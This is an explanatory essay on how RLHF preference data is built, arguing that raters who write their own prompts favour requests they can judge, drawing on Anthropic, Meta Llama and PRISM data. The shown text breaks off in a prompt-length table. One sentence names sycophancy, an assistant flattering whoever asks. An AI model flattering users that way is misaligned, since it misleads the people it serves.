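# Why raters write prompts they can judge, and what this does to AI preference data

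## How preference data is made and who writes the prompts

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a request to an AI system, two answers to it, and a label showing which answer a person preferred. Developers of chat assistants use this data to train their models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who choose between the answers are usually paid. They may be called annotators, labelers or crowdworkers, and "rater" covers all of these.

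In some of the best-known collections, the raters wrote the requests, or prompts, as well as choosing between the answers. People who have to judge the answers may tend to ask for things they can judge, such as a recipe or a short poem, and seldom for a review of a forty-page lease. The data would then contain few of the requests that specialists and professionals bring to an assistant, which might make the assistant worse.

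### From a choice to a trained assistant

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing. Developers then usually fine-tune it on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the next stage, RLHF, in four steps. First, raters rank different outputs. Where several raters ranked the same outputs, the developers combine their rankings. They then train a second model, the reward model, to give any output a score that reflects the rankings. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

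Preference data can come from everyday questions. In one example from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), the prompt is a request for interesting flavorings to mix into beef patties. One answer lists mayonnaise, mustard and other condiments that people have used. The other is a question about whether the user wants something like a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The rater preferred the first answer. Anyone who has cooked a burger could have an opinion on that choice, and many cooks would disagree with it.

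The reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). The usual training loss for a single pair, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) gave it in *LLAMA 2*, is

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula rests on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, a statistical method for turning paired comparisons into scores. Under that model, σ of the score difference is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer to the second, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice the rater really made. If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is 0.5 and the loss about 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss 0.13; if it trails by two points, 0.12 and 2.13. Training lowers the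 total loss, so it pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the rejected one's, and pushes hardest where the reward model had the order wrong.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt changes nothing. The reward model therefore learns how answers to the same prompt compare, and the total loss is a sum over the prompts people supplied. If nobody asked for a lease review, no term in the sum covers one, and the score the reward model gives a lease review depends on what it learned from other requests.

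Touvron and colleagues used two methods for the last step. In rejection sampling, the assistant produces many answers to a prompt and is trained on the one with the highest reward score. In proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the assistant produces one answer at a time and is updated as it goes. Both methods also need prompts, and some came with each new batch of preference data, so rater-written prompts could shape this training as well as the reward model. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the preference pairs. It depends just as much on which prompts are in the data.

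Assistants also learn from signals other than preferences. Developers can reward correctness directly when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a piece of code can be tested. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a set of 2026 course slides, describes preferences as what to use when there is no right answer. A gap in preference data is therefore likely to do less harm for technical requests with checkable answers than for requests such as legal advice.

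### Two jobs and who does them

Making a preference pair involves writing a prompt and judging the answers. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, Lambert argues for collecting preferences because people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. But someone still has to write the prompts, which determine the range of topics a model trains on. According to Lambert, prompt writing is now a main use of human data, along with help on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

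Developers have divided the two jobs in at least five ways:

- One rater does both. Anthropic and Meta worked like this in the two collections described below.
- A rater judges answers to somebody else's prompts. For *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian-language dataset, prompt designers wrote many of the prompts from scratch, and two separate groups of raters then assessed five answers to each prompt for relevance and fluency. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 drew on a mix of customers' prompts and prompts its raters wrote.
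- Users judge answers to their own prompts. ChatGPT has shown some users two replies side by side and asked for a choice. Arena, a public site for comparing models, does the same and allows a tie, and many products simply offer a thumbs up or down. Some companies train on these votes, while others only use them to compare models.
- Experts do both, each within a field where they hold a degree, a licence or work experience.
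- A model writes the prompt, and often labels the answers as well. For *TaP* (2025), GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 generated prompts and language models labeled the preferences. As a check, three PhD students labeled the pairs for 300 of the prompts. They agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, and with the models about as often or more, up to 90%.

A single project can use more than one source of prompts. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India started with preset prompts and then wrote their own. They were told to go by personal opinion alone, so they could judge the answers to almost any request, because a person can hardly be wrong about which answer they like.

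Whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers is an open question, which Lambert traces to the researcher John Schulman. The concern is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to flatter whoever is asking. Separating the jobs makes long conversations hard to collect, because somebody has to pick a reply before the next message can follow. It would remove the writer's reason to keep to easy subjects, but the judge would then get requests they may not understand.

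### Anthropic's helpfulness data, 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early preference data. In a chat window, a rater asked a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, for help with any task that text alone could handle. The rater received two replies, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. In a parallel collection, raters used nearly the same interface to try to provoke harmful replies.

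Raters marked how strongly they preferred one reply over the other, and the instructions told them to press a button near the middle if the replies were equally good or equally bad. The researchers then left out every comparison with the weakest available preference. This rule probably favored comparisons that raters could judge on its own. If a rater asked a hard question, couldn't tell which reply was better, and pressed a middle button, the pair would not be used to train the reward model.

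Anthropic began with US workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and found that roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers assessed these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, kept a list of "select" workers, and hired more through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The select group grew to around 30, half from each site. The MTurk half supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, because they took on more work and were paid per task, which encouraged quick conversations. In a survey of 28 select workers, 16 had a college degree and four more had a graduate or professional degree.

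| Part of the helpfulness data | Source of the replies | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The first model available | 44,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several samples (most often 16), picked by a reward model | 52,000 |
| Online | RLHF-trained models, updated about weekly for some five weeks | 22,000 |

That is about 118,000 comparisons, most of them on subjects that a few dozen people thought to raise.

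Like the raters, Bai and colleagues favored familiar ground. They wanted tasks "as intuitive and familiar as possible" because they reasoned that human feedback is most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalize. Other parts of their procedure encouraged less familiar topics. In a message to the select workers, they suggested pasting in a long document, such as a Wikipedia article, and asking questions about it. They also discouraged repetition, and thought this might have led experienced workers into more esoteric conversations.

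The researchers screened workers by spot-checking their writing, not by measuring how often others agreed with their labels, because they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. Agreement between the researchers and the raters was only about 63%. When the researchers tried having raters review one another's conversations, raters who more often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A company that paid or dismissed raters based on such a score would unintentionally penalize them for writing hard prompts.

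### Llama 2, 2023

Meta's collection for Llama 2-Chat, an assistant with publicly released weights, was about twelve times as large. Raters found through outside vendors wrote a prompt, then chose between two answers from different variants of the model. They also marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Touvron and colleagues chose this two-way format over others mainly to gather the widest range of prompts. The comparisons came in fourteen weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 to 249,356 and totaled 1,418,091 for helpfulness and safety combined.

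Candidates for the work took four tests, which covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing; agreement with Meta's criteria on sensitive topics and answer quality; and writing sample responses. None tested knowledge of a particular field. In the last test, candidates chose at least six of 18 prompts to answer, so even at this stage they could stay with subjects they knew.

Meta also told its raters how hard to make the prompts. They were to start with "relatively simple" prompts for the first model and move in stages to more complex ones. Reward scores for answers to each new batch of prompts fell over time, which Touvron and colleagues took as a sign that the prompts were getting harder. The simple prompts in the early batches are therefore poor evidence that raters choose simple prompts on their own.

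Unlike Anthropic, Meta kept the near-ties. Its helpfulness reward model matched the rater's choice in 80.7% of the helpfulness test pairs where one answer was marked "significantly better", but in only 54.7% of those marked negligibly better or unsure, which is not much better than chance. Near-ties also became more common as the assistant improved, because raters more often had to compare two good answers.

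As Meta describes the procedure, its raters wrote the prompts for the preference data, and none came from Meta's users. Meta's explicit statement that it used no user data, however, refers to the 27,540 demonstrations for the earlier fine-tuning stage. Meta trained the helpfulness reward model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons plus an equal share from its safety data and from public datasets, which included questions from online forums. The model's training data could therefore include kinds of questions that Meta's raters didn't ask.

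Anthropic's 2022 data and the Llama 2 data are several years old, but they remain useful because their makers documented what they did. Much less is public about current practice. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model released with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it, and the balance of human and AI labels in the latest models is not public.

### The argument in four premises

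A request is judgeable for a given rater if that rater can tell its answers apart on their merits, with the time and tools allowed. A question about wound dressings may be judgeable for a nurse and not for an accountant. The worry about rater-written prompts then runs as follows:

1. Raters who write their own prompts mostly write judgeable requests.
2. These differ from the requests that users make. Specialist, professional and long-document work is scarcer among them.
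3. A reward model trained on the resulting pairs learns less about which answers are better for the scarce kinds of request.
4. An assistant trained to score well with that reward model inherits the gap.

The first premise alone implies an expertise ceiling, an upper limit on the difficulty of the requests in a dataset, set by raters' knowledge and time. The ceiling becomes a problem for users only when the other three premises also hold.

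Each premise could fail separately, so each gets its own test below. For the first, Anthropic and Meta both steered raters toward easy subjects, and their data make it hard to separate the effect of that steering from the raters' own inclination. Testing the second requires comparing the prompts with real use to see how far they cover the kinds of request that users make. Bai and colleagues give the third some support, because they trusted their reward model's scores as probabilities only on material like its training data, and only for users whom the raters represented well. They did not measure how quickly the scores become unreliable on unfamiliar requests. The fourth could fail even if the third holds, because an assistant also learns from pretraining, demonstrations and automatic checks.

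All four premises are about requests missing from the data. If a rater does ask a tax question but picks the wrong answer, that is a label error, a separate problem that collecting a wider range of prompts would not fix.

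## Why raters might ask only for what they can judge

A rater starts with an empty text box and has to think of something to ask, knowing that they will have to choose between two answers. According to the first premise, this knowledge and the way companies organize the work lead raters to ask mostly for things they can judge.

### What makes a request judgeable

The exact definition covers one rater, one prompt, and the pairs of answers that the models in use might give, excluding pairs that a competent judge with plenty of time would call equal. J is the share of these pairs on which the rater, with the time and tools allowed, picks the same answer as that judge. A rater who flips a coin has a J of about 0.5, and one who never errs has a J of 1. The prompt is judgeable for the rater if J is well above 0.5 and the rater chooses by weighing the answers' merits. Without the condition about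 merits, a rater who always picks the longer answer would count as a good judge of any prompt where longer answers happen to be better.

J depends on the models as well as on the rater. A weak model may give one sensible reply to a tax question and one that is obvious nonsense, and almost anyone can choose between those. If both replies are fluent and differ in one figure, the same person may be guessing. Bai and colleagues noticed that choosing between replies got harder as conversations became more sophisticated. So as models improve, a rater can lose the ability to judge replies to a request, even though the rater knows as much as before.

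People can judge an answer without knowing it beforehand or being able to write it themselves. Someone stuck on an anagram recognizes the solution on sight, and many people can pick out a good wedding speech but couldn't write one. People who don't know an answer can also often check it, if they have time, using a procedure that settles whether it is right, such as redoing a sum or opening a reference book.

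Feeling able to judge is the rater's guess at J, made before any answer exists. This guess, right or wrong, is what can influence the choice of prompt. A rater who guesses too high will write requests they can't judge, which leads to label errors, while one who guesses too low will avoid requests they could have judged, so those go missing from the data. Both probably happen. *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier research in which poorly performing crowdworkers overestimated their own ability.

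Raters can judge some responses without testing them if they have experience with the subject. A home cook might ask for a lentil curry and get two recipes they have never seen. They can't tell which tastes better without cooking both, and the job doesn't leave time for that. But if one recipe simmers red lentils for three hours, they know from experience that this is far too long.

A patient who has taken a drug for years can usually check an answer about a missed dose against the leaflet in the box. If they ask whether the drug explains a new symptom, they may be unable to tell a sound explanation from a merely plausible one, even though they know the symptom better than anyone. They may feel equally confident about both questions, because the drug is so familiar.

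A rater who can't read or write code can still judge some coding requests by running the results. For example, the rater might ask for a script to rename holiday photos, run both versions on a folder, and see that only one works. However, a trial run may not reveal that the working script overwrites files with the same name. If the company doesn't let raters run code, the rater can hardly judge the scripts at all.

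Raters can judge answers to many factual questions with a search engine. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset whose prompts came from users' conversations with chatbots, encouraged raters to search the internet before choosing. A rater can confirm the date of a treaty that way in a minute, but checking a long analysis of the treaty's legal effects could take days and might require training that a search can't provide. Search therefore lets raters judge more answers, but their expertise still limits them. It also helps only raters who use it, and Bai and colleagues didn't expect theirs to search much.

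### What raters think of asking

Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, argued that people need some knowledge of a subject to ask about it, both "to formulate the question and to interpret the response". They had noticed that beginners at a computing seminar asked little, while the more expert programmers had many questions and dominated the discussion.

Miyake and Norman tested the idea on 60 psychology students who knew nothing about computers. Half of the students first learned three commands of a simple text editor. Each student then read a manual for a different editor, in either an easy or a technical version, and said aloud every question that came to mind. With the easy manual, untrained students asked about an average of 15.1 separate points, and trained students asked about 5.9. With the technical manual, the averages were 12.5 for untrained students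 and 15.3 for trained ones. Because some students talked more than others, Miyake and Norman also adjusted the counts by how many questions each student had asked about an unfamiliar board game. After this adjustment, untrained students asked roughly half as much with the technical manual as with the easy one.

This gives the premise only partial support. Beginners asked less about hard material, but they still asked a good deal. The trained students asked least about the easy manual, presumably because they already understood it. Raters who follow their curiosity would then ask about things they partly know, where they can follow an answer but can't always tell whether it is right. The students also had a manual to ask about, while a rater with an empty prompt box has to choose the subject and may never think of an unfamiliar field. And because the students didn't have to judge replies,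 the experiment can't show whether having to judge makes people more cautious.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a direct look at what raters choose to ask. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Participants held some conversations about anything they liked, some about something that reflected their values, and some about something controversial. They wrote the opening prompt themselves and scored answers from up to four models. Kirk and colleagues then sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics by similarity of meaning. The instructions strongly affected which subjects people raised. When participants could talk about anything, they leaned toward popular culture, cooking and travel.

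In a survey before the conversations, participants also said what they used language models for. The most common use was research overviews (49%), followed by professional work (37%), creative writing (31%) and help with programming (27%). Yet none of the 22 topics is programming or office work, and the closest is job searching. At least some participants apparently made different requests in the study than they did outside it.

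This evidence is limited because about 30% of the prompts fitted none of the 22 topics, fewer than two in five conversations were of the free type, and the researchers had told the models to keep answers to 50 words, too short to help someone with a long document. A simpler explanation than reluctance to judge is that raters may have no real need in mind. A programmer taking part in a study, for example, probably has no broken program at hand and so asks about something like dinner instead. Both explanations would produce similar data, but they call for different remedies. Supplying documents or subjects might help raters who have no need in mind, while raters who avoid hard judgments might need someone else to judge the answers.

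Kirk and colleagues also tested whether participants' identities predicted their topics. After controlling for conversation type, they found that 11% of the relationships they estimated were significant at the 99% level. Older people, for example, talked more about elections and travel. The analysis covered gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion, but not education or employment, although the survey had asked about both. It therefore can't show whether people with specialist knowledge ask specialist questions.

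If raters ask about what they know, the range of subjects depends on who they are. In Anthropic's worker survey, 12 of 115 general workers (10%) and 4 of 28 select workers (14%) had a graduate or professional degree. Another 40 general workers and 5 select workers had a high-school education or some college. The select group matters more for the helpfulness data, because Anthropic mainly asked the general workers to provoke harmful replies. The published results don't include fields of study, but the four select workers with advanced degrees can cover only a few professions. Degrees are a rough guide to what raters know, since an electrician without one may ask excellent questions about wiring.

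### Instructions and pay

Bai and colleagues wanted familiar tasks, and their instructions used familiar examples to show workers what a good reply looked like. One example was a question about the price of flights from Dallas to Atlanta, and another was about introducing a new dog to a cat. Examples can set the level of what people write as effectively as a rule can.

The designers later sent select workers a message suggesting more advanced requests, which is evidence that they didn't encourage only simple ones. But most of the suggestions were for requests whose answers a rater can check at a glance, such as a summary "with exactly two bullet points", a text in capital letters, or a very short reply. Even when workers followed the suggestion to paste in a long document and ask about it, a patient rater could find the answer in the document. These suggestions probably increased the variety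 of tasks in the data more than the variety of subjects.

Partway through building Dolly, a dataset of human-written questions and answers, the data and AI company Databricks let contributors answer one another's questions. It asked them to choose only questions "they could be reasonably expected to answer correctly", according to a company statement quoted by Search Engine Journal. This limit is stricter than choosing questions whose answers they could judge, because contributors had to write the answers themselves. It is a sensible way to avoid wrong answers, but it also means that hard questions may never be answered.

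Pay can have the same effect without any instruction. Suppose a rater earns $2 per conversation. A six-minute chat about recipes pays $20 an hour, while a question about a pasted lease that takes 20 minutes to read and judge pays $6 an hour. Anthropic paid its MTurk workers per task, and Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. They raised MTurk rates for tasks that took longer, for example because a slower model wrote the replies, but a worker who chose a subject that took longer to judge wouldn't necessarily have benefited.

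Small changes in pay alter what crowdworkers choose to do. *Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses from the Crowd* (2014) showed MTurk workers vague images and let them write a description, vote for an existing one, or abstain. When writing paid 20 cents and voting paid 4, workers wrote in 39 of 100 cases. When both paid 8 cents, they wrote in 13 of 100. Cutting the pay for writing further had no consistent effect. *CRWIZ* (2020), a system in which pairs of crowdworkers talk through an emergency, first paid a flat $1.40 per dialogue. Workers talked more after it switched to pay that rose with the dialogue's length, plus a bonus for completing the task. Neither project measured whether pay affects the subjects people raise, but both suggest that raters would respond if easy subjects paid better.

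### Agreement scores

Companies often check raters by comparing their labels. Usually, researchers carefully label a small set of items, mix these in with the ordinary work, and see how often each rater matches the researchers and the other raters. This requires everyone to label the same items, which doesn't happen in open-ended conversations because every rater writes something different.

Under peer review, Anthropic's alternative, workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Bai and colleagues also considered scoring workers on their reviewing, but those scores matched poorly with the researchers' spot-checks of each worker's own conversations. The researchers gave no figures for either finding.

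Anthropic didn't filter its workers by agreement, so any pressure from agreement scores to avoid hard topics can't explain much about its dataset. Meta did use agreement for admission. In one of its four tests, candidates graded and ranked answers, and had to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions to pass. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their data, found it unclear whether these tests applied to the raters who produced Llama 2's preference data. An entrance test also can't penalize raters for the subjects they choose later. Continuous agreement scoring would probably push raters toward easy prompts, but neither collection shows this happening.

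### Questions from people who want to know

Question-answering datasets had a similar problem before chat assistants existed. For SQuAD, a widely used dataset from 2016, crowdworkers read a passage and wrote questions about it. The answer was in the passage in front of them, so they could judge answers to every question they wrote. Natural Questions instead used queries that people had typed into Google because they wanted to know something.

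People who don't know the answer write messier questions. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) examined 800 questions from Natural Questions and a similar dataset, TyDi QA, that had no answer in the Wikipedia article supplied. Sometimes the article was the wrong place to look, or a full answer required information from several paragraphs or articles. Other questions were faulty. One was just the name of an album, and another was about a 2008 Harry Potter film, though none came out that year because the studio had delayed it. Someone who writes a question while looking at the answer has little reason to produce any of these. Raters who write about subjects they know may likewise make fewer mistaken assumptions than real users. The comparison isn't exact, since a chat rater has no answer in view while writing.

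*TyDi QA* (2020) is also the clearest evidence that people can ask what they don't know as part of a job. Its makers showed question writers a short piece of a Wikipedia article and told them to ask something that it didn't answer and that they really wanted to know. The question could be on any subject, however loosely related. An annotator looked for a passage that answered it in a separate step, so the writers didn't need to know the answer.

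One of the English questions is "What are the types of matter?" The person who wrote it may not have known the answer, but it is in school textbooks. So getting raters to ask about things they don't know would not be enough to produce specialist or professional requests.

The OpenAssistant project divided the work of collecting assistant data in a similar way. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 volunteers took on separate tasks, such as writing prompts, writing replies and ranking replies. The organizers told prompt writers to ask the kind of thing people take to "search engines or specialists", and to make some requests that need specialized knowledge. They told volunteers who graded individual replies to research the facts and to skip a reply if they couldn't tell whether it was valid. Separating the tasks removes prompt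 writers' reason to avoid questions they can't judge, but the replies to hard prompts may then go ungraded.

The English part of the collection includes topics from cooking to quantum physics, but Kilcher and colleagues didn't measure how many prompts needed expert knowledge. They suspected that the volunteers' interests had skewed the data. Of the 270 volunteers who answered a survey, 89% identified as male, and the median age was 26. To partly remedy the skew, they suggested using random Wikipedia pages to choose topics.

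Crowdworkers can also come up with worthwhile tasks when they have wide freedom. In *Democratizing AI* (2018), they designed their own problems for a machine-learning system to solve, with little instruction. Many of the problems were important and learnable, though some were trivial or badly designed.

### A trial of ways to get harder questions

Nangia and colleagues randomly assigned MTurk workers to four procedures for writing multiple-choice questions about a passage, to compare ways of getting harder questions. One group only wrote questions. A second group also explained the reasoning behind each question and what made it challenging. The other two groups completed a tutorial and three practice rounds with feedback after each, and only the better writers continued. Researchers gave all the feedback in one of these groups, while crowdworkers took over after the first round in the other.

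The researchers measured difficulty as the gap between people's accuracy and a model's on questions where the human checkers all agreed. A wide gap means that people could answer the questions but the model often couldn't. They tested two question-answering models, RoBERTa and UnifiedQA.

| Procedure | Gap with RoBERTa (points) | Gap with UnifiedQA (points) | Agreement among checkers | Cost per question |
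|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 7.0 | 2.9 | 0.81 | $1.75 |
| Writing and explaining | 5.5 | 2.9 | 0.77 | $2.00 |
| Feedback mostly from crowdworkers | 9.7 | 1.4 | 0.71 | $5.00 |
| Feedback from researchers | 13.9 | 6.7 | 0.67 | $4.23 |

(Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha over the sampled questions, including those on which checkers disagreed; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The last cost includes the researchers' time.)

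Feedback from researchers roughly doubled the gap for both models. Asking for explanations didn't help, and nearly half of the explanations in a sample of 100 were copies or near-copies of others. Feedback from crowdworkers had mixed results, and the biggest rise in difficulty in that group came after the one round that researchers had graded.

Training and selection together produced harder questions, but the trial can't separate their effects, because only about a fifth of the workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round. The writers could still judge the harder questions, because the researchers had picked passages that non-experts could follow, such as letters, travel writing and fiction, and the writers knew which answer was right.

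The agreement column supports what Bai and colleagues noticed in conversations. The people checking the questions agreed less as the questions got harder. They agreed least on questions from the best-trained writers, so a manager who looked only at agreement would have rated those writers lowest.

Nangia and colleagues also compared their questions with those in two existing datasets, CosmosQA and QuAIL, which were harder still. Writers for those datasets had instructions to focus on particular kinds of question, for example about the order of events. The passages also came from different sources, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

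### Free and assigned subjects

*ClimateGPT* (2024), which describes a language model for climate questions, reports on 99 non-expert annotators who wrote prompts together with answers. At first the annotators could choose any topic within climate, and they produced "too many simplistic and overlapping" pairs. The data became more diverse and interesting after the team gave each annotator a specific topic.

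This is close to what the first premise predicts, but the team noticed it during a project and reported no counts. The annotators may have improved with practice. They also had to write the answers, which is harder than choosing between two. The early prompts could have been simple for that reason, or because many people given the same broad subject think of the same few questions.

No published study appears to have tested how raters' prompts change when they don't have to judge the answers, though such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Raters would be randomly split into two groups, one told that they would judge the answers to their own prompts and the other that an expert would. If the second group asked more questions they couldn't have judged themselves, the need to judge would be part of the reason raters ask only for what they can judge. A third group with assigned subjects would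 show how much comes from a lack of ideas.

For now, the first premise rests on incentives and indirect evidence. There is stronger evidence that raters with a free choice often ask simple, everyday things than that they do so because they will have to judge the answers. The reason makes little difference to coverage, because a request is missing from the data whether raters avoided it or never thought of it.

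## Which requests go missing: technical, professional and long-document work

If raters mostly ask for things they can judge, their data should contain little coding, little specialist professional work and few questions about long documents. The second premise is that users make these requests more often than raters do. Companies seldom publish figures for either group, and those they do publish rarely measure the same thing.

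### Coding and other technical work

Touvron and colleagues had people compare Llama 2-Chat with rival models on about 4,000 prompts. None of the prompts involved coding or reasoning, which they noted as a weakness of the evaluation. These were test prompts, so they don't show what raters wrote for the preference data. But an assistant that was poor at code could still have done well in the evaluation. A company that leaves the same kinds of request out of both its training data and its tests may never notice the gap.

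Meta gave more detail about its next family of models. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its researchers divided the preference data into four domains:

| Domain | Share of comparisons | Average turns per conversation | Average tokens in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 4.1 | 36.4 |
| Coding | 6.93% | 3.2 | 113.8 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 1.6 | 46.6 |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 1.8 | 77.1 |

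(A token is a word or part of a word. A hundred tokens are roughly 75 English words.)

Raters wrote the prompts, as they did for Llama 2. Every turn of a conversation counts as a comparison, so a long chat about holidays adds more to the total than a short reasoning problem. General English would make up less than 82% of the total if each conversation counted only once.

The shares reflect what Meta set out to collect, and raters with a free choice might have written even fewer coding prompts. Meta trained a separate code model partly to get better human annotations for coding. Suitable mathematics prompts become scarcer as questions get more complex, so the researchers listed mathematical skills and asked people to supply prompts for them.

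Whether 7% is too little coding depends on which users you compare it with. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a representative sample of conversations from the consumer version of ChatGPT, up to July 2025, and found that programming was a relatively small share. A United Nations University summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, gives the figure as 4.2% of messages. Compared with what those users ask for, Llama 3's preference data has plenty of code.

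Data from consumer accounts miss a lot of technical work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals generally manage. It excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. OpenAI also says in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that technical work is likely moving to coding agents. Programming could therefore shrink as a share of chat messages even as people use AI for more programming.

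Two other sources give higher figures. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) draws on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share with researchers. Technical help, which includes programming, made up 8.97% of the Australian conversations, and 96.64% of that help was for work. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations with its assistant Claude by their main output, and code and technical work accounted for about a sixth. That figure covers ordinary chat and Cowork, an agent product, but not Claude Code, which is mainly for programmers. The Decoder reported that coding was the top use, at 35%, in a wider count of Claude conversations from February 2026.

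| Data | What each unit is | Technical share |
|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | A comparison, one per turn | 6.9% coding |
| UNU, on consumer ChatGPT | A message | 4.2% programming |
| *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* | A conversation | 9.0% technical help |
| Anthropic, on chat and Cowork | A conversation, sorted by its main output | About 17% code and technical work |
| The Decoder, on Claude in February 2026 | A conversation | 35% coding |

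Llama 3's coding share, 7%, is higher than consumer ChatGPT's but less than half of Claude's. A company building a general assistant for the public could reasonably have thought that was enough, while one whose customers are mostly programmers would need far more. This comparison therefore only partly supports the premise for technical work as a whole.

The claim that hard-to-judge requests go missing may hold better for difficult technical work. The average coding prompt in Llama 3's preference data was about 85 words long, which is enough room for a short function but not for several files of a large program. Hard requests can also disappear after someone has written them. When Meta's researchers prepared coding examples for fine-tuning, they used earlier versions of Llama 3 to score each answer for correctness and style, and kept only those with full marks. Performance on benchmarks fell,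 mainly because this rule had removed a disproportionate number of challenging prompts. They fixed this by revising the answers to some of the hardest prompts until those answers passed.

Something similar may have happened to the preference data. Meta trained only on pairs where the rater had marked one answer "better" or "significantly better" than the other, which excluded closer comparisons. It didn't report whether this removed more hard prompts than easy ones.

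Meta also had less need for raters' preferences about code, because a computer can run code and check it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, written by models and checked by software or other models. One stated advantage of synthetic data was that it is "unconstrained by the expertise level of annotators". Code made up 14.89% of the fine-tuning examples, about twice its share of the preference data. Reasoning and tools made up 21.19%, more than three times their share of the preference data. A skill's low share of the preference data can therefore mean that the developer taught it in another way.

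### Professional work

Professional requests are harder to count than coding requests because neither of Meta's papers breaks down its prompts by profession. Llama 3's "general English" category includes knowledge questions and precise instruction-following, so it could contain a question about drug doses, a cover letter and a quiz about films.

The figures for real use are better, but they vary widely by product. Chatterji and colleagues found that more than 70% of consumer ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% earlier. Work use was more common among educated users in highly paid professions. The Australian WildChat figures imply that about 61% of those conversations were for work, perhaps because the two services have different users. Anthropic classified around 35% of Claude chat and Cowork conversations as personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends; the rest were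 for work or coursework.

Much of this work is writing. UNU reports that about 40% of work messages on ChatGPT concern writing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), based on conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also found that work use leaned heavily toward writing. When people use Claude for work, the most common outputs are documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%), email drafts (7%) and analyses or summaries (6%).

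An ordinary rater can judge a good deal of professional writing. Most people who write emails at work can tell a clear, polite one from a clumsy one, whatever the sender's job. If raters seldom ask for emails to suppliers, it is probably because they have no suppliers to write to. Lack of expertise matters for a smaller group of requests, such as a patient's discharge summary or a tax opinion, where choosing between two fluent answers takes training.

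None of the usage studies counts how many requests need a professional judge, but several include indirect evidence. OpenAI listed health-related documentation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks on consumer ChatGPT in early 2026. Anthropic estimated how many years of education someone would need to understand each prompt. Prompts that led to academic papers averaged more than 16 years, roughly a bachelor's degree, and 15% of those conversations were at PhD level. Prompts for recipes averaged fewer than ten years. Reading level is a weak measure of difficulty, because a hard question can use simple words.

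EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of 207,049 sessions in which people used Claude for research. The figure covers only research sessions, so it doesn't show how common research is among all requests. A rater would find data analysis hard to imitate without a dataset.

Professional work is so varied that raters would probably miss some tasks even if each one were easy to judge. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic found more than 3,000 different work tasks in conversations on Claude.ai. The ten most common, mainly related to coding, accounted for 24% of conversations, a share that fell to 19% by February. The rest were spread over thousands of tasks. The few dozen people who wrote most of Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data could hardly have thought of them all.

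Timing also affects which requests go missing. In the June report, tax-related conversations in the United States were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Raters who worked in July would have had little reason to think of tax, whether or not they could judge the answers.

The most direct evidence that raters leave out professional work is still the PRISM study by Kirk and colleagues, in which work was a common use of language models but office work was not among the prompt topics. This supports the claim for everyday office tasks. Raters plausibly also leave out requests that only a professional could judge, but nobody appears to have published a count of such requests that would settle the question.

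### Prompt length

Long documents leave a clearer trace, because anyone with the data can measure how long the prompts are. Touvron and colleagues compared Meta's preference data with several public datasets:

| Dataset | Where the prompts came from | Average tokens in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | Raters | 15.7 |
| Anthropic Helpful | Raters | 17.7 |
| Meta (helpfulness and safety) | Raters | 31.4 |
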